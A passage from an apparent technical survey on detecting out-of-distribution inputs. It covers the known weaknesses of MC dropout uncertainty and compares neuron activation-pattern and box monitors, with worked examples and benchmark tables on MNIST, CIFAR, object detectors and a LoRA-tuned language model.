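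In this arrangement, one ordinary run is enough to calculate the logit variance exactly, because the formula needs only the activations from that run and the known weights and dropout rate. Repeated passes would only estimate the same variance. Changing the dropout rate with the weights held fixed doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

None of this carries over to dropout in earlier layers, because the masks then affect which later units switch on. Suppose the two units with activations 2 and 1 feed a ReLU unit that computes max(0, a₁ − 3a₂), and this unit feeds the output with a weight of 1. The ReLU unit is off in an ordinary run, so the formula applied to the last hidden layer gives a variance of 0. With dropout on the first two units at a rate of 0.5, the four masks give outputs of 0, 4, 0 and 0, whose variance is 3. The spread depends on how missing units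 affect the rest of the network, and is usually measured by running the passes.

### Gaps in the training data

For a network with a single hidden layer, the formula gives a stricter limit. Each activation is max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the square of such a function is convex. The variance is a sum of these squares with positive coefficients, so it is convex too. This means that on the straight line between two inputs, the variance never rises above the larger of its values at those inputs.

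Dropout disagreement can be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on the training data. Suppose a network has two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with output weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5. The variance of its output under dropout is x². If the training data lie around x = −1 and x = 1, the variance is about 1 near the data and 0 in the middle of the gap between them.

A short version of this argument appears in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). Foong, Burt and colleagues prove it in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) for MC dropout with ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs. Their theorem covers every setting of the weights, so a better optimiser or prior cannot remove the limit.

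Exact Bayesian inference on the same kind of network does not have this problem. Foong and colleagues trained on two clusters of points in a plane and compared MC dropout with two references for the exact posterior. The first was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way of sampling weights from the posterior. The second was the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its layers grow infinitely wide. Both references gave markedly larger variance between the clusters than at them, while MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as at them.

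The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, some setting of the weights lets MC dropout match any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. However, ordinary training did not find such settings. They compared the standard deviation of MC dropout with that of the Gaussian process at 300 points along the line through both clusters. Between the clusters, the dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small, while at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Adding layers did not help. When they started variational training from weights that already gave a raised variance between the clusters, training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

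Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same flat spread in networks with two hidden layers. They drew 15, 50 or 150 training points from a sine wave plus a quadratic, leaving out every input between −0.5 and 0.5. Each hidden layer had 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled with a form of HMC. The confidence intervals of both widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the variance of MC dropout stayed nearly constant across the whole range. When they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout variance grew by a similar amount everywhere.

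In the two-dimensional test, the training data surrounded a circular hole containing ripples that no model was trained on. The Gaussian process needed 500 samples to fit the area around the hole, and the dropout network, now with 124 units per hidden layer, needed 10,000 for a similar fit. Inside the hole, the Gaussian process became less certain, but the dropout network made large errors with the same variance as elsewhere.

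Djupskås and colleagues then retrained the one-dimensional network from different random seeds, which set its starting weights and other random choices. Each run fitted a somewhat different curve with the same flat variance. When they pooled predictions from several seeds on the 50-point problem, the spread widened in the gap and beyond the data, much as it did in the two references.

This happens because the pooled variance is the average variance within each network plus the variance between the networks' means. Say four networks each have a dropout variance of 0.04. Where there are data, all four predict 1.0, and the pooled variance is still 0.04. In the gap they predict 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, which adds 0.085 and roughly triples the total to 0.125. The rise comes entirely from differences between training runs, which a deep ensemble also measures. Pooling networks trained without dropout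 gave a shape even closer to the Bayesian references. Pooling also requires training several networks, which MC dropout was meant to avoid.

Djupskås and colleagues caution that these are simple regression problems and that further experiments are needed before rejecting Monte Carlo dropout entirely. The comparison is also imperfect because the Bayesian network used tanh units while the dropout network used ReLU, and the Gaussian process had a covariance function that makes uncertainty grow away from the data by design.

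The carbon dioxide example of Gal and Ghahramani, where the spread kept growing with distance, is consistent with these results. Their network extrapolated far beyond one end of the data, where ReLU activations can grow without limit and, by the formula above, increase the spread. A gap, by contrast, has data on both sides. Images are different again because they have thousands of pixel values, and a new image rarely lies between training images in any simple sense. Foong and colleagues make the same point about their theorem. For dropout just before the output, though, the limit still applies to the last layer's activations in a network of any depth. If the activations for an unfamiliar image lie on the line between those of two familiar images, its logit variance cannot exceed the larger of their two variances.

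### The amount of data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dropout spread may not. They show that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This holds for any network, loss and regulariser, provided that the dropout rate and the strength of the regulariser stay fixed and that training minimises the average loss exactly. Duplication doesn't change the average loss for any given weights, so the same weights still minimise it. For example, if two examples have losses of 3 and 5, the average is 4 whether the dataset contains one copy of each or two.

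A Bayesian who treated the copies as fresh measurements would become more certain. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent measurements is uncertain by 0.1, and the average of 400 by 0.05. Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since real datasets do not grow by exact duplication. They add an example that does not depend on duplicates, a linear network with d units under dropout that learns the mean of some numbers. Its predictions have a standard deviation of

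σ = μ · √( r / ((1 − r)d) )

where μ is the mean of the predictions. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, σ is a tenth of μ, whether the network learned from ten numbers or ten million.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, confirmed a similar formula by experiment. They trained a linear network with 500 units on 3,200 numbers with a mean of 10, once with a standard deviation of 1 and once with 10. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the formula predicts a variance of 0.199 in both cases. The measured variances were 0.214 and 0.249, so a tenfold increase in the data's standard deviation hardly changed the variance of the networks' outputs.

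Verdoja and Kyrki saw related behaviour in a small non-linear network trained to learn a constant value from noisy data. When its last layer included a constant term, training stored the value there and set the weights to zero, so the passes agreed perfectly everywhere. Without the constant term, the spread between passes on other curves grew and shrank with the size of the output. They suggest that non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this dependence, and so recommend using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

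One reply to the lemma is that weight decay should be weakened when the training data are duplicated, because in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation its strength is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Foong and colleagues note this condition too. The lemma then no longer applies, but the linear example of Osband and colleagues does not improve. Weaker decay allows slightly larger weights, which increases μ and σ by the same proportion, so σ remains the same fraction of μ at any strength of weight decay.

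Learning the dropout rate is a better answer. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already responded to an earlier form of Osband's criticism in *Concrete Dropout*. They concede that a fixed rate is a defect, because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. Their method replaces the mask's zeros and ones with numbers that are almost always close to 0 or 1 and vary smoothly with the dropout rate, so training can adjust the rate by gradient descent, like any weight.

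The objective for learning the dropout rate comes from the same variational theory. One term favours rates near 0.5, where the entropy of the mask is highest. Its weight is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so with more data the fit matters more, which lowers the rate. Gal and colleagues tested this on data from a straight line with added noise, using between 10 and 10,000 points and networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the number of points grew, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic spread fell with them.

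This addresses the main problem shown by the lemma, though Osband and colleagues point out that the method has no guarantee of how closely it approximates exact inference. It is also weak evidence about detection, because Gal and colleagues measured the spread on test inputs from the same source as the training data. The spread could shrink on all inputs as the dataset grows without being larger on unfamiliar ones.

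Choosing the dropout rate by hand is difficult. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that 0.1 was the best rate for every network tested on CIFAR-10 but performed badly for ResNet-18, a standard network, on ImageNet, where the paper settled on 0.05. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) finds that maps of dropout uncertainty on a toy problem are highly inconsistent across dropout rates, training lengths and network sizes.

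The lemma is less of a problem for a detector than it seems, because AUROC depends on how inputs rank against each other, and the lemma does not determine how the spread at one input compares with the spread at another. Duplicating only part of a dataset changes the average loss, so having more data in one region can still affect the result.

This failure can still do harm when a program uses the spread to choose which examples to learn from next. Foong and colleagues tested this on a ship propulsion dataset of 11,934 examples, each with 14 numbers. The program started with five random examples and added the one with the highest variance, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the error on held-out data. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

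| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random choice | MC dropout, highest variance | MC dropout, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by variance cut the error of the Gaussian process to a third or less. With MC dropout, the same method tripled the error of the network with one hidden layer and made little difference to the deeper ones. Foong and colleagues traced the failure to clusters that the program had already sampled heavily. The dropout variance did not fall there, so the detector still treated familiar examples as new.

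### Point masses and the true model

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the form of the approximate posterior. Each dropout mask gives one setting of the weights, so the distribution is a finite set of isolated points, with zero probability everywhere else. Training chooses only one set of weights, and the masks produce the other points by setting some of those weights to zero. The positions of those points therefore come from the design of dropout and don't indicate which other weights are consistent with the data.

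They illustrate this with a ten-parameter regression model, a weighted sum of ten bump-shaped functions spaced evenly along an axis. The training data come from a model of exactly this form, with a little noise. None of the 1,024 possible dropout masks produces the true function, so MC dropout assigns it zero probability, while Gaussian approximations to the posterior all give it a positive density.

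The zero alone proves little, because any finite set of points will almost certainly miss a target drawn from a continuous range, however close the points come. Le Folgoc and colleagues get the same zero for a single trained model without dropout. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, agree that the KL divergence between such a distribution and the true posterior is undefined. But they prove that the repairs proposed by Gal and Ghahramani, including the narrow Gaussians, lead in the limit to a single well-defined objective.

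Using their objective to approximate a cloud of points by a flat surface gives principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. The surface is a useful summary of the cloud even though it misses almost every point. An approximation can therefore preserve what matters for a given purpose even when it gives the truth zero probability.

For detection, the positions of the points matter more than the zero. Suppose we simplify the regression so that the ten bumps do not overlap and each weight affects only its own stretch of the axis. As in the original, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 1. If ten measurements fall at the centre of one bump, the exact posterior for its weight has a standard deviation of about 0.08. If no data fall on a bump, the standard deviation stays at 1,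 so the uncertainty is largest where data are missing.

MC dropout with weight decay reverses this order. The second weight has no data to fit, so weight decay pulls it to zero. It is then zero under every dropout mask, and all passes give the same output on that stretch. A weight fitted to 1.2 alternates between 1.2 and 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 at a dropout rate of 0.5. A detector that used the spread would flag the familiar stretch and accept the unfamiliar one.

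In this model, a poor posterior makes a poor detector, but this isn't true in general. An approximation that made every standard deviation three times too large would be a bad posterior but would still rank inputs as well as the correct standard deviations would. In ImageNet tests by Galil and colleagues, MC dropout outperformed softmax confidence, though only slightly when both used entropy.

A good posterior also doesn't guarantee a good detector. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. With common designs, the resulting uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly.

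The posterior depends on the prior as well as the data. If the prior allows only straight lines, two noise-free points determine the whole line, and the exact posterior is completely certain at any distance from them. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) argues that there is a trade-off, because the assumptions that let a network generalise well also reduce its uncertainty away from the data. If so, the spread of a dropout network's predictions might stay partly flat even if dropout approximated the posterior perfectly. In the gap experiments, though, the methods used as references for exact inference did show the expected rise.

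Bayesian methods may be most useful when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores outperformed their ordinary counterparts. With so few images, many different networks fit the training data, so the networks that a Bayesian method averages over disagree more.

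## Monitors that record which units switch on and their ranges

The spread between dropout passes reflects the training data only through the weights. An activation monitor compares a new input's activations directly with those recorded on the training data. The simplest monitors record only whether each unit was on or off, or the lowest and highest values it reached.

### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build their monitor after ordinary training and leave the network unchanged. Their motivating example is a scooter that a car's vision system labels as a car. The procedure has five steps:

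1. Choose a ReLU layer close to the output, where units generally respond to high-level features of the image.
2. Run the training images through the finished network and keep those it classifies correctly.
3. For each of these images, write a 1 for every unit in the layer with a positive activation and a 0 for every other unit. This list is the activation pattern.
4. Store the patterns in a separate set for each class.
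5. In operation, look up the pattern of each new input in the set for the class the network predicts, and raise a warning if it is missing.

Because the sets are separate, a pattern common among handwritten 3s still triggers a warning if the network labels the input an 8.

An exact lookup would raise too many warnings. A layer of 40 units allows 2⁴⁰ patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and the 60,000 training images of MNIST can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept any pattern within a Hamming distance γ of a stored one, where Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. They call the accepted set the γ-comfort zone.

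Suppose a layer has four units, and the correctly classified training images of some class produced only the patterns 1100 and 1110.

| γ | Patterns added at this step | Accepted in total, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1100, 1110 | 2 |
| 1 | 0100, 1000, 1101, 0110, 1010, 1111 | 8 |
| 2 | 0000, 0010, 0101, 0111, 1001, 1011 | 14 |

The pattern 0011 differs from 1110 in three positions and from 1100 in all four, so the monitor still rejects it at γ = 2. It rejects only one other pattern, 0001. Setting γ = 2 makes the monitor almost useless in such a small layer, but in a layer of 40 units the monitor accepts only 821 patterns around each stored one.

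### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart of yes/no checks that ends in "accept" or "reject". The diagram for 1100 and 1110 needs three checks. It rejects the pattern if unit 1 or unit 2 is off, skips unit 3 because both values are allowed, and accepts the pattern if unit 4 is off. A lookup makes at most one check per unit, so the time it takes depends on the size of the layer, not on the number of stored patterns.

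The diagram also makes it easy to enlarge the set. To increase γ by one, the program removes the condition on one unit at a time and combines the results. For example, removing the condition on unit 1 from 1100 leaves –100, where the dash allows either value, and this adds 0100 to the set. Doing this for every unit gives all patterns at a distance of at most 1. Repeating the whole step gives γ = 2.

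The weakness of a BDD is that it can grow very quickly when the patterns share little structure. Its size also depends on the order in which it checks the units. In their tutorial on such monitors, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

The 2018 paper puts the practical limit at around 200 units, but it can be much lower. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) ran out of memory on an 8 GB laptop while building the diagrams for a layer of 84 units.

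For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the units that matter most to the decision. They calculate how strongly a class's logit changes with each unit's activation and keep the units with the largest effect. In the last hidden layer, this effect is the weight from the unit to the logit. The monitor ignores the remaining units, so it misses unfamiliar inputs that differ only in those units.

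BDDs are still in use for fast lookups. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) uses them to check whether a new input to a system is close to any earlier one, and uses a slower exact search when the BDD lookup is inconclusive.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on two classifiers. For MNIST, they monitored all 40 units of the last hidden layer. For GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images in 43 classes, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and monitored 21 of the 84 units in the layer. The table gives their results on validation images, which come from the same source as the training images. The last column follows from the others and the MNIST network's error rate of 1.19%.

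| Dataset | γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that are misclassified | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |
| GTSRB | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | – |
| GTSRB | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% | – |
| GTSRB | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | – |
| GTSRB | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | – |

The network misclassifies 119 of 10,000 MNIST images. At γ = 2, the monitor flags 19 of these errors and 41 correctly classified images, so flagged images are misclassified about 27 times as often as images overall, but it misses the other 100 errors. At γ = 0, it catches 82 of the 119 errors but also flags 684 correctly classified images.

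The same calculation doesn't work for the traffic signs because the network's error rate covers all 43 classes, while the monitor covers only the stop sign. At γ = 0, the calculation would give flagged errors as 3.33% of all images, more than the network's total error rate of 3.27%. The high flag rate at γ = 0 probably reflects the small amount of training data. Henzinger and colleagues point out that GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so many ordinary patterns never appear in the record.

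Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing γ until a flagged validation image is also likely to be misclassified. Their table reports results on the same kind of data they use to choose γ, which may make the chosen setting look somewhat better than it is. More importantly, none of these images is out-of-distribution. The table shows how often the monitor flags familiar images and how many of the flagged images the network misclassified, but not how many unfamiliar objects, such as scooters, the monitor would catch.

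### What a warning guarantees

Cheng and colleagues say their monitor gives a "sure guarantee" that a flagged pattern is new, whereas statistical methods make probabilistic statements. At γ = 2, a warning means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern that differs from the flagged one in two or fewer units. This follows from how the program builds the record and requires no assumption about the data. They argue that the guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify for driving, where real conditions will differ from any test set and undermine claims based on test statistics.

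The guarantee doesn't mean that the network's answer is wrong for a flagged input, since the network classified 68% of the flagged MNIST images correctly at γ = 2. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that pass, because an image of an unknown class may produce a stored pattern. Enlarging the set admits patterns that no training image produced, such as 1111 in the four-unit example. Only tests on new kinds of input can show whether they tend to produce new patterns in a given network.

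### Recording the range of each unit

An on/off pattern treats an activation of 0.1 and one of 50 as the same. A box monitor, or interval monitor, takes the size into account by storing the lowest and highest activation of each unit on the training data. If aⱼ(x) is the activation of unit j for input x, the bounds are

mⱼ = min aⱼ(x) − δ and Mⱼ = max aⱼ(x) + δ

where the minimum and maximum run over the training inputs and δ is a small margin. The monitor warns if the activation of any unit falls outside its interval. With one dimension per unit, the intervals together form a box. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, two groups arrived at the idea independently at about the same time.

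Henzinger and colleagues build separate boxes for each class. In their worked example, four training inputs of one class give two monitored units the activations (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for this class runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The other class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first unit and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new input with activations (0.35, 0.5) passes if the network predicts the first class and triggers a warning if it predicts the second. An input with activations (0.2, 0.4) triggers a warning whichever class the network predicts.

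A box stores only two numbers per unit, however many training inputs there are, and a new training input can widen it without a rebuild. It also works with any activation function, not only ReLU. But a box doesn't capture how units vary together. If two units were always both at 0 or both at 1 in training, the box also contains (0, 1), a combination that never occurred and that an on/off monitor with γ = 0 would reject.

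Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping the activations of each class into clusters and fitting one box to each cluster. In the example, one small box would surround (0, 0) and another (1, 1), leaving (0, 1) outside both. They also tried octagons, which add constraints on every pair of units. On MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs and raised fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

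Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on new classes, which the 2018 study did not do. They trained networks on some of the classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, then ran the monitored networks on test images of all the classes. For comparison, they used a threshold on softmax confidence, which performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional ones were correct. Their count of correct warnings includes warnings about familiar images that the network misclassified, so it doesn't measure the detection of new classes alone.

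They also built boxes from both the training images and the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated false alarms, because the monitor had already recorded every test image from those classes. The monitor still often detected almost as many novelties as before, so the boxes could grow to cover the familiar test images without taking in many unfamiliar ones.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that once a network's boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would widen them, any input that triggers a warning does not belong to the predicted class. This guarantee is stronger than the on/off monitor's, but no finite dataset can confirm that the boxes have converged.

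The box monitor was also faster in use. It checked the 10,000 MNIST test images in 2 seconds with four monitored layers, while the BDD monitor took 17 seconds with one layer. Henzinger and colleagues report that the box monitor took 8 seconds to build and the BDD monitor took 48. However, the 8 seconds appear to leave out clustering, which took another 159 seconds on average, so the box monitor was probably slower to build.

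### Allowing for small perturbations

A monitor that raises false alarms too often is of little use in a vehicle. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found that small changes in lighting on a laboratory race track could trigger warnings when nothing unusual was happening. To reduce these false alarms, he records, for each training input, the full range of activations that slightly altered versions of that input could produce.

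The designer chooses a layer and a maximum change Δ for every unit in it. Choosing the input layer allows every pixel to change by up to Δ. A program then calculates bounds on the activations in the monitored layer. For example, if a monitored unit computes 2a − b from two earlier activations, and a training input gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the ordinary monitor records 0.7. If Δ = 0.1, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the robust box monitor widens its interval to include 0.4 to 1.0.

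The on/off version records a 1 if the whole range is above the threshold for "on" and a 0 if none of it is. With b = 0.9, the range runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so the unit could be on or off, and the monitor records a dash to allow both values. A pattern such as 1––0 stands for four patterns, but the BDD stores it with two checks, one for the first unit and one for the last.

Cheng proves that if the robust monitor warns, every training input differs from the new one by more than Δ in at least one unit of the chosen layer. The guarantee therefore rules out false alarms caused by small changes to training inputs. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as moving an object sideways in the image, which can alter many pixels by more than Δ.

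The method also makes the monitor less sensitive. In a deep network, the program calculates the bounds layer by layer as if every unit could reach its worst value at the same time. The recorded ranges are therefore wider than necessary, and more unfamiliar inputs fall inside them undetected.

On the race track, the robust construction cut the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that means one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of one every 16. The detection rate for dark conditions, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Cheng calls this a preliminary evaluation and adds that some other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning.

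The same paper combines patterns and ranges by giving each unit two bits instead of one. Three thresholds divide the unit's activations into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. This keeps more detail, but Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart the intervals are. Moving from 01 to the neighbouring interval 10 changes two bits, while moving from 00 to 10, two intervals away, changes only one.

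### Patterns from large image classifiers

Modern image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which have far more than 200 units. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. A layer with 512 channels of 28 × 28 positions has 401,408 activations. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) shorten the pattern and drop the BDD, and they call their method NAP, for neuron activation patterns.

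To shorten the pattern, the monitor keeps only one value per channel, usually the largest, which reduces the 401,408 activations to 512. It then sets channels below a chosen percentile to 0 and the rest to 1. If four channels have maxima of 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 5.0 and the cutoff is the median, the pattern is 0101. The pattern records only which features appeared most strongly, not where they appeared in the image.

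The program stores the training patterns as a plain list instead of a diagram, and compares each new pattern with all of them. The comparison uses XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ, so counting the 1s gives the Hamming distance. A graphics processor can do many of these comparisons at once. The list is small, since 60,000 patterns of 512 bits take up less than 4 megabytes.

The detection score is the smallest distance to any stored pattern. Cheng and colleagues fixed γ before building the monitor and got a yes or no for each input. A distance can instead be compared with any threshold afterwards, which makes it possible to calculate AUROC. Olber and colleagues compute a distance for each of several layers and combine them, either by rescaling and adding them or by majority vote.

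The tests of NAP used two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and seven image datasets. Each of the 308 experiments used three of these datasets: one as familiar data, one as unfamiliar data for tuning the detector, and one as unfamiliar data for testing it. This is harder and more realistic than tuning and testing on the same unfamiliar data.

The table gives the AUROC on VGG-16 for each training dataset. STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs of objects and animals. The Mahalanobis detector also monitors activations but measures their distance from each class's average.

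| Training data | Softmax confidence | MC dropout | Mahalanobis | NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.937 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.741 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.887 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.772 |
| STL-10 | 0.694 | 0.702 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.670 | 0.684 | 0.843 | 0.929 |
| Average over all experiments | 0.762 | 0.798 | 0.884 | 0.914 |

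NAP had a higher AUROC than MC dropout for every training dataset, by margins ranging from 0.01 on CIFAR-10 to 0.25 on STL-10. MC dropout improved on softmax confidence mainly for digits and clothing, and hardly at all for photographs. On ResNet-50, NAP was only slightly ahead of the other detectors, with a best average of 0.857 against 0.856 for ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input.

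NAP has more settings to tune than most of its competitors, including the layers, the percentile and the way of reducing each channel to one value. Choosing them requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, which the original on/off monitor and a basic box monitor don't need. Olber and colleagues picked the versions of NAP for the final comparison by their average accuracy over the same experiments. The versions they tried ranged from 79.55% to 83.26% on VGG-16, so this selection may partly explain the best version's lead of about one percentage point over Mahalanobis (82.29%). The lead over MC dropout (73.29%) is too large to be explained this way.

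The method is fast enough for live use, taking 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50. MC dropout was faster in the same test, at 3 and 7 milliseconds, even though the monitor runs the network only once. The monitor must also search its stored patterns, and a graphics processor can run several dropout passes in parallel.

### Patterns in object detectors

An object detector finds several objects in an image, so a single pattern for the whole image would not show which object is unfamiliar. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) adapt the method by extracting one pattern per predicted object, and call this version NAPTRON. It takes the pattern from the part of the detector that assigns classes, which has only a few layers. For each class, it stores the patterns of correctly detected training objects.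 A new object's score is the Hamming distance from its pattern to the nearest stored pattern of its predicted class.

Olber and colleagues ran two tests, each with three detectors. In one, they trained the detectors on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection, and tested them on COCO, which has 80 classes including those 20. In the other, they trained on four classes of BDD100k, a set of driving scenes, and tested on all ten. They counted an unfamiliar object only if the detector had drawn a box around it and assigned it a known class, so the scores don't cover objects that the detector missed entirely.

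| Detector | Test data | Detector's own confidence | MC dropout | NAPTRON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.746 | 0.685 | 0.779 | 0.822 (VOS) |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100k | 0.655 | 0.578 | 0.699 | 0.725 (VOS) |
| RetinaNet | COCO | 0.743 | 0.502 | 0.775 | 0.772 (OpenDet) |
| RetinaNet | BDD100k | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.647 | 0.593 (GMM) |
| FCOS | COCO | 0.726 | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.728 (GMM) |
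| FCOS | BDD100k | 0.633 | 0.510 | 0.698 | 0.707 (GMM) |

The figures are AUROCs. NAPTRON had the highest AUROC in three of the six cases and the lowest FPR95 in all six. VOS, which trains the detector with artificial outliers, had a higher AUROC on Faster R-CNN, the only one of the three designs it works with. GMM, which fits bell-shaped distributions to the logits, had a slightly higher AUROC on FCOS with driving scenes. NAPTRON still made many errors, with an FPR95 between 0.57 and 0.61 on COCO and between 0.76 and 0.87 on BDD100k.

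MC dropout did worse than the detector's own confidence in all six cases and was close to chance in three of them. Its score was the variance between passes, so this is evidence specifically against using disagreement between passes as the score. Olber and colleagues wrote their own version of MC dropout but used published code for the other methods, and a different implementation of dropout might do better.

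They also tried replacing the distance to the nearest stored pattern with the average distance to all stored patterns of the class. In the layer they recommend, the AUROC on Faster R-CNN hardly changed, from 0.771 to 0.773, and in an earlier layer it rose from 0.710 to 0.766. The average distance has a simple formula:

average distance = Σⱼ |xⱼ − fⱼ|

where xⱼ is the new input's bit for unit j and fⱼ is the share of stored patterns in which that unit is on. For the stored patterns 1100 and 1110, the shares are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average distance of 0011 is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. A monitor based on this score needs just one number per unit and class, and no list of patterns. Its good performance suggests that, in these detectors, much of the signal comes from how often each unit switches on, and less from particular combinations of units.

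### Later box monitors

*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) extends the box monitor to a language model given extra training on medical exam questions. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The monitor takes the output of one of these matrices for each question, groups the training questions into clusters and fits a box to each cluster. It widens every side of a box in proportion to the standard deviation of the activations in that direction, so that rephrased versions of familiar questions still fall inside.

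Wu and colleagues also added a training penalty that keeps a question and its rephrased version close together in activation space. With this penalty, the box monitor rejected 55% of anatomy questions, 91% of nutrition questions and 95% of law questions. A Mahalanobis detector on the same model rejected 25%, 35% and 96%. The box monitor also rejected fewer rephrased medical questions, 3% compared with 7%.

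Without the penalty, the boxes had no such advantage. At the widest setting tested, the monitor rejected 22% of anatomy questions and 55% of law questions, while Mahalanobis rejected 24% and 81% and raised fewer false alarms. Most of the gain therefore depends on the change in training and can't be had by adding a monitor to a finished model. The test used one small model with half a billion parameters and only 100 questions per subject.

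*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box monitor's yes-or-no answer with a count of how many values lie outside their intervals. If a class has two boxes and an input violates three intervals of one and one interval of the other, its score is 1, the smaller count. A user can then tolerate a few violations instead of raising an alarm at the first.

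For convolutional layers, the method summarises each channel by its lowest and highest values and the share of positions where it is active. These shares determine the clusters, which makes them a graded version of the on/off pattern. The boxes use all three summaries and the activations of the last hidden layer.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested how the choice of layers affects detection on ResNet-18, using the near and far categories of the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

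| Layers monitored | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
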